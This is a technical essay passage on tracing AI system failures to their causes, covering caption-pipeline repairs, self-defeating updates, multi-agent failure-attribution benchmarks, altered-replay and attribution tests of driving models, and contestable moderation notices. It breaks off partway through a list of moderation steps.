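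An auditor should therefore ask for the outcome of every combination of repairs, not just the shares. Real failures can have several joint causes, as the Tempe crash did. For two stages, v(both) − v(captioner) − v(classifier) + v(none) is −1 when either repair is enough and +1 when both are necessary. The number of combinations doubles with each added stage. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) mentions that Baidu's self-driving system Apollo combines 18 learned models, which would mean 262,144 combinations for a single error.

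### Repairing a captioning system by hand

The most thorough early test of the repair rule used a system that wrote captions for photographs. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) paid crowdworkers to correct the output of each of the system's three stages, then ran the later stages on the corrected output. Other workers rated the resulting captions.

A visual detector first listed words for the contents of the picture, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000, and scored each one. A language model then wrote 500 likely sentences from those words, without access to the picture. Finally, a reranker compared the sentences with the picture and chose one. The workers corrected the detector by adding and removing words, the language model by striking out sentences that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and the reranker by picking the best of its top ten sentences.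 They did not see the picture when they corrected the language model, so they had only the information that it had.

| Stage repaired | Satisfactory captions, out of 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Repairing the reranker helped more than repairing the detector, which the designers had expected to matter most. The exercise cost $1,850, much less than rebuilding the wrong stage would have cost.

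These gains depend on what the workers could do at each stage. The sentence they chose at the reranker became the final caption, so no later stage could undo the repair. Only the 80.8% of images with at least one suitable sentence in the top ten could get a suitable caption this way. At the language model, workers could only delete sentences, not write better ones, so the gain of 1.5 points is a poor estimate of what a better language model would achieve. In one case, the detector's list included "horse" both before and after the repair, but the scene was so unusual that the language model wrote no sentence that described it.

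The main results cover five of the eight possible combinations of repairs and leave out the three pairs, so nobody can calculate exact Shapley shares from them. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from repairing everything, but this does not show that the stages hardly affect one another. Images on which either of two repairs was enough raise the sum of the separate gains relative to the joint gain, and images that needed both repairs lower it, so the two effects can cancel out in the average.

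Some repairs made captions worse. Correcting the detector's list of activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, partly because the language model could not form sensible sentences with the corrected words. It produced "A woman holding an office", for example. In another picture, a teddy bear wearing glasses sat on a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed a computer, and the system's caption had the bear sitting on top of one. With "computer" removed and every correct word given full confidence, the caption became "a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear". The language model evidently assigned a higher probability to a person in glasses than to a bear in glasses, so it added a person.

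Under the repair rule, the detector was not at fault in the teddy bear case because correcting it did not help, even though it had listed an object that wasn't there. A failed repair shows that fixing a stage alone isn't enough in the current system, but the stage may still be faulty.

### The blender on the cake

For one photograph, the system produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of 0.57, which is low but not negligible. The language model then used the word in an odd sentence, which it ranked only 108th out of 500, as Kästner and colleagues note. The reranker chose that sentence despite the doubtful word.

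Each stage could have prevented the caption, and it is unclear whether any of them broke a rule. A detector that gives 0.57 to an absent blender may be working as well as could be hoped, if about half of the objects it scores that way are present. The language model's job was to write plausible sentences from uncertain words. The reranker may have had no good sentence to choose from, since none of the top-scoring ones was particularly apt.

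Kästner and colleagues compare this with tax software in which one component calculates a person's income, another calculates the deductions, and a third writes the return. If the deductions are wrong because the income figure was wrong, the income component is at fault and the deductions component isn't, because it correctly processed the number it received. Correcting a component can expose a hidden bug elsewhere but can't introduce a new one. This reasoning works because a specification determines the right output for every input. A learned detector has only a set of examples and an acceptable error rate, and an error rate doesn't determine whether a particular output was a fault.

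Kästner and colleagues point out that most ordinary software also has informal or incomplete specifications, and that engineers can usually write a specification when a dispute arises. Some learned stages can be specified too. For example, a platform could require captions to copy all visible text and mention any weapon. An auditor could then check a caption against those requirements without deciding whether it was good in general.

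A fault can also lie in the interface between stages. One of the photographs showed a guitar, but the detector's vocabulary had no word for it. Repairing outputs within the existing format can't reveal such a fault. Someone has to change the format and rerun the system.

### When a better stage makes the system worse

The teddy bear case is an example of entanglement, where changing one stage alters how well another works. Retraining the later stages after every change doesn't always remove the problem, as Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail*. They call an update self-defeating if it improves a stage on that stage's own test but makes a later stage worse, even after the later stage has been retrained.

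To explain how this happens, they divide the error of a two-stage system into parts. Consider four error rates:

- E₀ is the error of the best possible model with access to all the original input.
- E₁ is the error of the best possible second stage, given what the first stage passes on.
- E₂ is the error of the best second stage of the type the designers chose, such as a classifier that can only draw straight boundaries.
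- E₃ is the error of the second stage that training actually produced.

The avoidable error is then

E₃ − E₀ = (E₁ − E₀) + (E₂ − E₁) + (E₃ − E₂)

The first part, the upstream error, comes from information the first stage lost, as when a caption omits the skunk. The second, the downstream approximation error, arises because the chosen type of model can't make full use of what it receives. The third, the downstream estimation error, arises because training used too few examples or didn't find the best model of that type.

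Suppose the four rates are 2%, 5%, 6% and 9%. The upstream error is then 3 percentage points, the approximation error 1 and the estimation error 3. A new first stage preserves more information, which lowers E₁ to 4%, but its output follows a more complicated pattern, so E₂ rises to 8% and E₃ to 10%. The system's error rate has risen from 9% to 10% even though the first stage has improved. An auditor who compared only the first stage's test results would approve the update.

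The upstream error can also rise, because the first stage's test may not measure what the later stage needs. A model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may do so by treating all dogs alike, which is useless to a later stage that has to identify breeds. If there are two first stages and one improves by becoming identical to the other, the later stage loses a separate source of information.

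Wu and colleagues tested the idea on the kind of system a self-driving car might use. One model compared images from two side-by-side cameras and estimated disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right images. The system used disparity to calculate distance, and separate detectors then used the result to find cars and pedestrians. The old disparity model was trained to minimise errors in distance, while the new one was trained to minimise errors in disparity itself. The average error on the disparity test fell from 1.28 to 1.21.

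The team retrained the detectors on the new model's output. For cars, average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100, fell from 39.91 to 38.75 with one type of detector and from 33.64 to 32.78 with another, probably because most cars were far away. The new model's error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that distance. The disparity test gave the most weight to points that mattered least for finding cars, so the upstream error had probably increased.

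This explanation doesn't work for pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres. The new model gave better disparities at that range, but one pedestrian detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. The other detector's score barely changed, though it lost about two points on a measure of position seen from above. Wu and colleagues suspected that distant pedestrians in the training data, whose outlines had become noisier, made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. They retrained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only. Switching to the new disparity model then raised their scores from 30.53 to 34.20 and from 44.10 to 46.14, so the better disparity model had exposed a fault in how the detectors learned.

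The experiment also shows a weakness of the repair rule. When Wu and colleagues substituted the true disparities, the first car detector's score rose from 39.91 to 68.06. By that test, the disparity model was a major cause of missed cars and the obvious stage to improve, but the improvement they made to it lowered the score. Substituting perfect values shows how much a stage's errors lower the score in total, while a real update removes some errors and adds others.

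End-to-end training could avoid some of these failures, since it would adjust the disparity model directly based on the car detector's errors. Wu and colleagues warn that it isn't a general solution, because different detectors may need the same model to be accurate in different ways. Here the car detector needed accuracy at long range, while the pedestrian test rewarded accuracy nearby.

### Automating the search

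Hand repair is slow and needs people who know the right answer. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't require a known right answer. It uses metamorphic relations, properties that should still hold after a change to the input. For example, adding artificial fog to a picture should not make a detector report new objects or relabel the ones it still finds. The method runs the system on the original and the altered picture, records what each stage did, and counts how often each stage broke one of its relations.

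Chowdhury and D'Souza reject the first-error rule because a stage can pass on a subtle error that none of its relations covers, so that the first visible violation appears at a later stage. SETA instead calculates how often each stage deviated across all the runs in which something went wrong. Dividing each stage's figure by the total is supposed to give its share of the blame.

They applied it to a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which an object detector calls up to five classifiers to read signs and signals. In fog, the scores were 0.45 for the detector, 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. The detector had the highest score under all ten reported kinds of distortion, so it looks like the stage to improve first.

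There are good reasons not to read the scores as shares of blame. Shares should add up to 1, but the published scores add up to 1.05 for changes in brightness and about 0.10 for one type of noise. SETA also counts any deviation by any stage as a system failure, whether or not the final output was wrong. If fog hides a speed sign from the detector, the speed-sign classifier never runs, but the published algorithm adds to both stages' counts, so the detector's error raises the classifier's score.

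In a check on a different system, SETA estimated the accuracy of three image classifiers to within two percentage points. But those classifiers worked independently on the same pictures, so the check doesn't test attribution between stages that depend on each other. Chowdhury and D'Souza describe their scores as correlational. An auditor can use SETA to find a fragile stage but would still need a repair to establish that the fragility caused a particular error.

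The faulty stage is easier to find if every stage answers the same question and the right answer is known. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) describes such a pipeline, built from three language models. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked on the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic saw the work of both and gave the final answer. The study used 673 programming, logic and school examination questions and tested eight ways of assigning three models to the roles.

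Because each stage produced a letter, a program could label every change as a repair or a harm. If the final answer was wrong, the blame went to the stage that made the earliest unrepaired error. The planner's error rate ranged from 0.79%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on programming, to 40.49%, for GPT-4o on examination questions. As the planner in two pipelines, GPT-4o gave 213 wrong answers on the examination questions, but those pipelines ended with only 84 wrong answers between them, so later stages must have repaired at least 129.

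Barrak concludes that most lasting failures begin with the planner, but the rule for assigning blame makes this result likely. When all three stages gave a wrong answer, the rule attributed the failure to the planner, even though the executor and the critic had also read the question and could have answered it correctly. It would do the same if one model filled all three roles and didn't know the answer. Replacing the planner or the critic might help in such a case, but the error counts can't show which.

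The record-keeping did not reduce accuracy in this study. On all three sets of questions, the best pipelines with structured handoffs matched the best single model or beat it by at most about one percentage point. They cost two to three times as much as simple single-model baselines and were considerably slower.

### Failures in teams of language models

Most tasks don't have a letter to check after each step. Developers now often divide work among agents, which are language models with assigned roles and tools such as web search. A team of agents resembles a pipeline, except that the same agent may act many times and the order may vary. The team's log can be long, and every step is written in readable language, so the log is a fair test of whether readable records are enough to find a fault.

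Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failures of 127 such systems. For each failure, annotators marked the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The researchers then asked language models to find the responsible agent and the exact step. The best method for finding the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for finding the step was right in 14.2%.

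The definition combines the repair rule with a preference for the earliest step. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) states it formally as a test that keeps the log up to a given step, replaces that step with the ideal action, and lets the agents continue to see whether they succeed. The test requires knowing the ideal action, and it identifies no step when two corrections are necessary, since neither works alone. *DCFA* (2026) extends the definition to such cases by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This helps when success can be partial, but in the version of the upload filter that needs both repairs, neither repair achieves anything alone, so the two stages still tie.

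Later work improved the scores, partly by giving the models better records.

| Test | What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | Agents' outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, reading step by step, three newer models | Agents' outputs | 41–47% | 22–27% |
| TraceElephant | Agents' outputs | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant | Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
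| TraceElephant | Full trace, with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The second row comes from *DeFA* (2026), which also reports that the same models came within three steps of the right one in about 60% of cases. That may be close enough for a developer to know where to start reading.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) present TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures. They argue that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the logs provided, because those logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. An agent that answers the wrong question may have misread its instructions or received the wrong ones. Adding the inputs and a description of the system raised a model's accuracy at identifying the exact faulty step from 17% to 30%. Replay from a suspected step added three more percentage points. In these tests the model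 also had the correct answer to the task, which an auditor may not have. Without that answer, accuracy from the full trace fell to 26.1%.

Chen and colleagues also assign blame differently. If a later agent is supposed to check for errors and misses one that the team could still have corrected, they count the missed check as the decisive step. A planner's mistake that a critic misses would therefore count against the critic in TraceElephant and against the planner in Barrak's study, even if the logs were identical.

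People also disagree about which step is faulty. The annotators of Who&When were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs differed in up to about 60% of cases. In the paper's example, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts their decision to start by writing code, so the two blame different steps. The paper concludes that low scores on earlier benchmarks reflect the demand for a single right answer more than the limits of the models. The scores probably reflect both, but a stronger model can't remove the part caused by analysts applying different standards to the same step.

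Researchers can avoid the disagreement by creating failures with a known cause. According to *ReCast* (2026), the 12,326 failures in Who&When Pro were made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the runs that then failed. Removing the error restores success, so each label satisfies the repair rule by construction.

Inserted errors can leave marks in the text that reveal where they are. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting classifier that scored each step separately, so it couldn't check one step against another. It still found the faulty step in 95% of runs in one Who&When Pro system and 100% in another. In the second system, GPT-4.1 read whole logs and found the faulty step in 58.8% of runs. The written reasoning in that system also stopped after the inserted error in nearly every log. Models trained on these labels scored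 at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error, because the models had learned to find where the text stopped.

On another benchmark, AFTraj, which mixes inserted errors with natural ones, a similar classifier and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3%. The classifier correctly attributed 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 correctly attributed 48.1% and 54.5%. A company that advertises a high score for its attribution tool should therefore disclose how the failures in its test arose.

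Replay can provide labels for natural failures when a program can check the outcome. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) did this for tasks that change database entries, by correcting a step and checking the final state. When the agent had failed to make a necessary change, there was no wrong action to correct, so the label defaulted to the point where the agent gave up. Omissions are difficult for any rule for assigning blame. The missing balloons are another example, because the caption contains no false word for an auditor to replace.

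Zhang and colleagues found that automated attribution works better in aggregate than on individual cases. It is therefore useful to a developer who wants to know which agent to improve, because scattered mistakes can average out over hundreds of failures. It is much less useful to a user whose picture a platform has blocked, or to an investigator trying to explain a single crash.

### Conditions for reliable attribution

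Attributing a failure to a stage works best when each stage has a specification that its developer wrote before the failure. The tax program has one, and so does a multiple-choice pipeline, where the specification is the right letter. Without a specification, the analysts in the study by In and colleagues could read the same log, reason competently and blame different steps. An upload filter can come fairly close to having one if the platform lists what a caption must include and defines each category in writing.

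The auditor also needs a correct value to replace the faulty one, and enough access to rerun the later stages with it. People can write a better caption or delete a mention of a blender that isn't there. They can also correct a list of objects if they have video or another independent record of the scene. Outsiders can rarely run the later stages themselves, so a regulator would have to ask the developer to make specified corrections and report the results.

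The stages should also be only weakly entangled. An auditor can test this by repairing stages in combination as well as separately, and by substituting correct outputs in cases that the system already got right. If decisions get worse, later stages have come to depend on earlier errors, and the auditor can no longer rule out a stage just because repairing it didn't fix the decision. Nushi and colleagues saw a slight effect of this kind when they corrected the detector's words for pictures that already had satisfactory captions.

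If a pipeline meets these conditions, an auditor can correct its intermediate outputs, which is more useful than only being able to read them. Many current modular systems don't meet the conditions. In a design like Waymo's, someone can add a missing pedestrian to the object list, but nobody can write out the correct learned vector for that pedestrian. Engineers then have to work on the camera images or the training data, as they would with a system that has no stages.

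## Finding the cause of an error in an end-to-end model

If an end-to-end filter blocks the school gate photograph, an engineer can look for the part of the picture that the verdict depended on, the internal numbers that carried this dependence, and the training examples that produced it. They might find that the verdict depended on the lettering. This would identify a cause, but the filter has no separate caption to correct or classifier to replace.

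Most of the evidence comes from driving models, because researchers can measure in metres how far a planned path moves when they change something.

### Causal confusion

Many driving models are trained to imitate what a person, or a rule-based expert program, did in recorded drives. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) describes how this can go wrong. In their example, a light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard can match the recorded braking by braking when the light is on, without learning anything about pedestrians. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the model has no cue to start braking. A model trained with the dashboard covered has less information but can drive better, because it has to use the view of the road.

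Accuracy on recorded drives doesn't reveal this fault, because in the recordings the light was on whenever the driver braked. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) similarly argues that standard driving metrics can't distinguish causal reasoning from shortcuts in driving models that use language.

Later systems often rely on the car's own speed and motion the way earlier ones relied on the brake light. A car that is slowing down will probably keep slowing down, so a planner can predict much of the car's motion over the next few seconds without using information about the road. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) treats this over-reliance as a known weakness of end-to-end planners. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) report that their planner performed worse when they gave it the car's current speed, which they attribute to causal confusion.

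The researchers found another shortcut in the same planner, which had learned from a rule-based expert in the CARLA driving simulator. The expert pulls out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear, so in the training data a car that had already turned outwards always had a clear road. The researchers rotated the car by hand while traffic was approaching. In all four scenarios, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving once they had turned the car about 10 to 15 degrees. The planner also swerved for roadworks they had moved into the opposite lane. When they removed the cones but left the warning sign, the planner did not react.

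PlanT 2.0 receives a list of objects instead of images, so it resembles the planning stage of a pipeline. A readable interface therefore doesn't prevent causal confusion. It did make these shortcuts easier to find, because the researchers could delete a cone by editing the list. They expect most of their findings to apply to CARLA models that use cameras, since the fault comes from the training data, but they did not test this.

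Developers have tried to remove such shortcuts during training. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) mentions ChauffeurNet, an earlier driving model whose developers randomly withheld the car's past motion. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model's internal features to counter biases in the dataset. An auditor still has to find out what a particular decision depended on.

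### Altering the recorded scene

Altered replay tests a suspected cause directly:

1. Rerun the model on the original recording and check that it reproduces the decision. If the model generates its plans partly at random, repeat this to see how much they vary anyway.
2. Remove or change one object, fill in the background, and keep everything else the same.
3. Use an independent detector to confirm that the object has gone.
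4. Rerun the model and measure how far the plan has moved.
5. Make a control edit that should not matter, such as repainting a patch of empty road, and compare the effects.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six released driving models, including AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5. They erased a pedestrian from real camera frames and, separately, darkened the frames to look like night. An independent detector found the pedestrian in all of the original frames, 8.5% of the erased ones and 89.9% of the darkened ones. A model that uses the pedestrian and ignores the lighting should change its plan much more when the pedestrian is erased than when the frames are darkened. All six models changed their plans more when the frames were darkened. On one set of frames, erasing the pedestrian moved their plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as darkening did.

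The team then looked for cases that called for a reaction. They found 787 in which the path a model planned with the pedestrian erased came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. In only 15 of these (1.9%), including the pedestrian moved the planned path by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance. In most of the others, the model planned almost the same path with or without the pedestrian.

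This doesn't mean the models would hit 98% of pedestrians, since the plans cover only 2.5 seconds and a moving car would keep making new ones. The car was standing still in most of the recordings, so the researchers also entered speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second, which may not have matched the images. Even so, the six models scored only 0.00 to 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1 for how much safety a model gains by seeing the pedestrian. The paths human drivers took scored 0.57 by the same formula.

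Altered replay can miss a cause if the scene contains several reasons that are each sufficient for the same decision. For example, a car may stop for a person on a crossing and for two red lights, so erasing only one of them doesn't change the decision. The upload filter has the same problem, since either repair is enough, and the solution is again to test combinations.

Results for single objects can also be unstable. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed objects one at a time from 210 scenes and ranked them by how far each removal moved the path Alpamayo 1 planned. Across three runs with different random seeds, only 14.6% of the objects in the top three kept their exact rank, and 39.7% stayed in the top three. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. The averages made more sense. Removing a red traffic light moved the path by an average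 of 0.76 metres, and removing a green one moved it by 0.23 metres. The method therefore provides better evidence of how the model treats red lights in general than of why it stopped on one occasion. The set-up may have caused some of the instability, since the researchers blanked every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image.

An investigator may also want to know whether braking earlier would have prevented a crash. Testing this means changing the car's action, so the rest of the recording no longer applies. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) studies how to generate the video that the car's camera would have recorded in that case. Its approach suits roughly the first second after the change, before other road users have time to respond. A filter that classifies single pictures doesn't have this problem, because each decision consists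 of one classification.

### Attention and saliency maps

Altered replay needs a separate edit for each suspected cause, whereas attention and saliency maps can suggest causes without any editing of the scene. In a transformer, the type of network used in many recent driving models, attention weights control how strongly information from each part of the input flows into each output. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes a saliency map as highlighting the parts of a picture that have "more influence in the prediction". The claim that these parts influence the prediction is causal, so altered replay can check it.

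Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, checked the attention weights of PlanT 2.0 in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They deleted each object in turn and counted it as relevant if the planned speed changed by more than 2 metres per second or the path moved by more than 1.5 metres on average. The thresholds are high because listing the same objects in a different order could change the plan by almost as much.

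On straight single-lane roads with one relevant object, attention identified it 98.3% of the time. These scenes are an easy test, because attention is usually strongest on the object directly ahead, which is the only one likely to matter there. In scenes with two relevant objects, it found slightly under half of them. At one intersection, it picked out a car that was leaving and missed one that was crossing the planned path. Even at the most selective setting, only 18.5% to 27.9% of the objects it picked out on straight roads were relevant, and about half of those it picked out at intersections were.

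Some of these false alarms may be objects with a real but smaller effect, since a change of 1.5 metres per second in the planned speed was too small to count. The high thresholds don't explain the missed objects, though, because those objects had effects large enough to pass the thresholds.

Other evaluations don't test whether a heatmap shows what influenced the plan. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, by Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, scores heatmaps by their overlap with labelled pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. A heatmap can cover a traffic light exactly even if the plan would be the same without it.

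Maps may still be useful as a warning. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) uses them to predict errors by UniAD and two other end-to-end planners, and reports an AUROC of 0.77. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound plan, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An engineer could use the risk scores to decide which drives to examine first, then look for the cause with altered replay.

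### Probing and steering internal features

A probe is a small model that engineers train to read a property, such as the colour of a traffic light, from the internal numbers at one point in a larger model. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point, but the decision may not use it. Steering is an intervention test on hidden features, in which engineers change the internal numbers and see whether the decision changes.

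A single number inside the model is hard to label because it often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity at one point in the model as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a small research planner that uses one front camera and chooses among 50 proposed paths. They grouped features that tended to be active together, and could tell from the groups with 98.3% accuracy whether the car was due to go straight, left or right, although they had not given the autoencoder those labels. But the planner receives the intended direction as an input, so this shows only that the features preserved information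 the engineers already had. The camera image accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features directly, and for another 18.5% in combination with the intended direction and the car's past motion.

The next test is more relevant to finding the cause of an error. The researchers edited pictures to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded which features responded. They then increased those features one at a time, without editing the picture, and measured the effect on braking. If a feature becomes more active when a light turns red, increasing it should make the car brake harder. The effect was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the effect.

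Steering can therefore show that a feature affects braking, but a label such as "red light feature" is a weak explanation of why the car stopped. All these tests used recorded frames, so they don't show how a steered car would behave over time.

Looking at only one point in the network can also miss the cause. Panda and colleagues measured how much each removal changed Alpamayo 1's internal numbers at the point where its language model hands over to its path decoder. In about 17% of cases, these numbers changed less than the median, but the accuracy of the planned path changed more than the median. The researchers think the influence bypassed this point, although their measure may have been too coarse to detect it.

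### Tracing a decision to training examples

An engineer who knows what a decision depended on may also want to know which training data led the model to depend on it. Training-data attribution estimates how the decision would differ if the model had been trained without a particular example. The direct test is to remove the example and retrain the model, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computation.

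Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. Let θ be the model's learned numbers, z a training example with training error ℓ, and Q the quantity to explain, such as how far a car strays over a safety limit. The effect on Q of giving z slightly more weight is approximately

influence of z on Q = −∇Q(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here ∇ℓ describes how z on its own would change the learned numbers, H describes how strongly the training data as a whole limits that change, and ∇Q describes how the change affects the quantity of interest. A positive value means that giving z more weight would make the violation worse.

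*CUPID* (2025) uses influence functions to estimate how much each demonstration contributes to a robot's expected performance. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IF-CPS*, adapted influence functions to safety violations, but tested their method only on toy systems. They trained two-layer networks as controllers on 100 demonstrations each, some deliberately faulty, and used the method to look for the faulty ones. With 5% faulty, it reached an AUROC of 1.00 for a pendulum, compared with 0.72 for ordinary influence functions. With 10% faulty, it reached 0.92 against 0.50 for heating and cooling a building, but gave no advantage in a simulated moon landing. Results for a drone varied widely between runs. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, as they were in the logs of agent teams.

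A simpler kind of model allows an exact answer. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a simulated car that looks up its actions in a table instead of computing them with a neural network. They saved every training update, so they could leave some out and recompute the table. They examined 47 decisions where the trained car chose a different action from a version that went on to fail. In 46 of them, removing or neutralising a small group of bad experiences, usually one, made the car choose the failing version's action. In one example, the car brakes and steers left because it had accelerated straight ahead and left the road in training episode 435. Without that experience, it accelerates straight ahead.

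This explanation is very clear, but it depends on the table. Removing the same number of bad experiences from elsewhere never changed the decision, as the researchers expected of a table. In a neural network, every example adjusts numbers that many decisions share, so a decision may have thousands of small causes. This is probably true of the rotation shortcut in PlanT 2.0, because the expert drove correctly in each example and the fault came from a pattern across all of them. Attribution also can't identify a responsible example when the cause is a gap in the data, for instance if the training data never showed anyone stepping out from behind a parked van.

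### Checking a repair after retraining

Developers usually respond to a fault in an end-to-end model by adding examples of the right behaviour and retraining. Because different decisions depend on the same learned parameters, retraining can also change unrelated behaviour.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to train driving models to handle pedestrians who emerge from behind a vehicle. They inserted the vehicle and the pedestrian into reconstructions of real streets, and paired each scene with a control that had the vehicle but no pedestrian. After each round of training, they generated more scenes of the kinds the model still failed. After five rounds, the model ReCogDrive planned a collision-free path in 76.5% of test scenes, up from 39.0%. It braked unnecessarily in at most 1.3% of the control scenes.

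When the researchers left the control scenes out of the training data, the collision-free share rose to 94.4%, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. This version would have scored better on a test that contained only the original fault.

Even the better version learned only part of the intended behaviour. It slowed down as it approached the parked vehicle, but its braking was still limited once the pedestrian appeared. An auditor should therefore erase the pedestrian from the repaired model's scenes too, to see what its plan now depends on.

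Engineers look for unwanted changes with regression tests, in which they run the old and new versions on the same scenarios and list each scenario that only the old version passed. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) did this for two planners after retraining them on seven groups of driving scenarios in sequence. The table shows results from one set of runs on 56 simulated scenarios.

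| Planner and update | Passed before | Passes lost | Passes gained | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, all learned numbers retrained | 32 | 19 | 4 | 17 |
| PlanTF, small added parts trained, with earlier examples mixed in | 32 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Diffusion Planner, all learned numbers retrained | 48 | 14 | 3 | 37 |
| Diffusion Planner, small added parts trained, with earlier examples mixed in | 48 | 1 | 2 | 49 |

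The last update's total looks harmless, but the update broke one scenario that used to work. In the main set of 24 runs, no update measurably improved on the original planner when the simulated car had to carry out its own plans. Six of the 12 retrained PlanTF models matched the paths in recorded drives more closely than the original did, but all 12 drove worse in simulation.

A convincing test of a repair therefore includes new variations of the original failure, near-copies in which the old behaviour was right, and a broad set of scenarios that the old version passed. Luo and colleagues did some of this when choosing between versions. They rejected any version that braked unnecessarily in more than 10% of control scenes or whose error on ordinary driving rose by more than 10%, and they did not use the final test scenes to make these choices. Even if a new version passes all 200 of 200 randomly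 chosen scenarios, its true failure rate in such scenarios could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

Replacing only one stage of a pipeline can leave engineers with far fewer verdicts to recheck. Suppose a platform installs a new captioner in its upload filter and leaves the classifier and the rule alone. Any picture that gets exactly the same caption as before must get the same verdict, so engineers need to recheck only the pictures whose captions changed. After retraining an end-to-end filter, they can't rule out a change in any picture's verdict without running the new version on it.

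That advantage disappears if the stages exchange learned vectors, because a new first stage will usually change almost every vector slightly. It also shrinks if engineers retrain the later stages to suit the new one. Even when the advantage holds, the changed verdicts may not be better, as when the improved disparity model made car detection worse. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner work from lists of objects, as the planning stage of a pipeline does, so a learned stage needs the same regression tests as a complete end-to-end model.

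## Giving reasons that a user can contest in content moderation

Suppose a teacher posts a photograph of her school gate with the words "See you all on Monday", and the platform blocks it. She can appeal, but she can't rerun or retrain the filter, so how well she can argue depends on what the platform tells her. If the notice reads only "Your post broke our community guidelines", she has no specific claim to dispute. If it reads "We remove threats of violence. We took the words 'See you all on Monday' as a threat to the school", she can reply that the words welcomed new pupils, or that the rule covers statements of intent to cause harm and this sentence isn't one.

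A contestable reason consists of a stated rule and fact, either of which the user can dispute. Many decisions also depend on a threshold, such as how confident a model must be before the platform acts. A user who doesn't know the threshold can still dispute the rule and the fact, but can't argue that the case was too close to the threshold to justify the decision.

A trace helps engineers find a faulty stage. It might record that version 12 of the threat classifier gave the photograph a score of 0.83, but that gives the teacher nothing to dispute. A reason that a user can contest can be two sentences long and leave out everything an engineer would need. A platform can therefore keep excellent records and still send notices that don't help users contest its decisions.

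### A moderation stack step by step

A moderation stack is the sequence of tools and people a platform uses to decide what to do with a post. A typical stack has seven steps.

1. Matching. Software computes a fingerprint of the picture and compares it with a bank of material that the platform has already judged. A match leaves a pointer to the stored item and the policy it was filed under, but no finding about the new post.
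2. Text extraction. Character recognition turns lettering in the picture into text. This leaves a transcript, which a user could check in seconds.
3. Classification. Separate models score the post for types of harm such as nudity or self-harm. Each leaves a number.
4. Thresholds. Software compares each number with a cut-off and leaves a yes or no.
5. Policy rules. Fixed rules turn those answers into an action, such as removing the post or sending it to a moderator. This leaves the name of the rule and the action.
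6. Human review. A moderator judges uncertain or reported posts and leaves a category, sometimes with a note.
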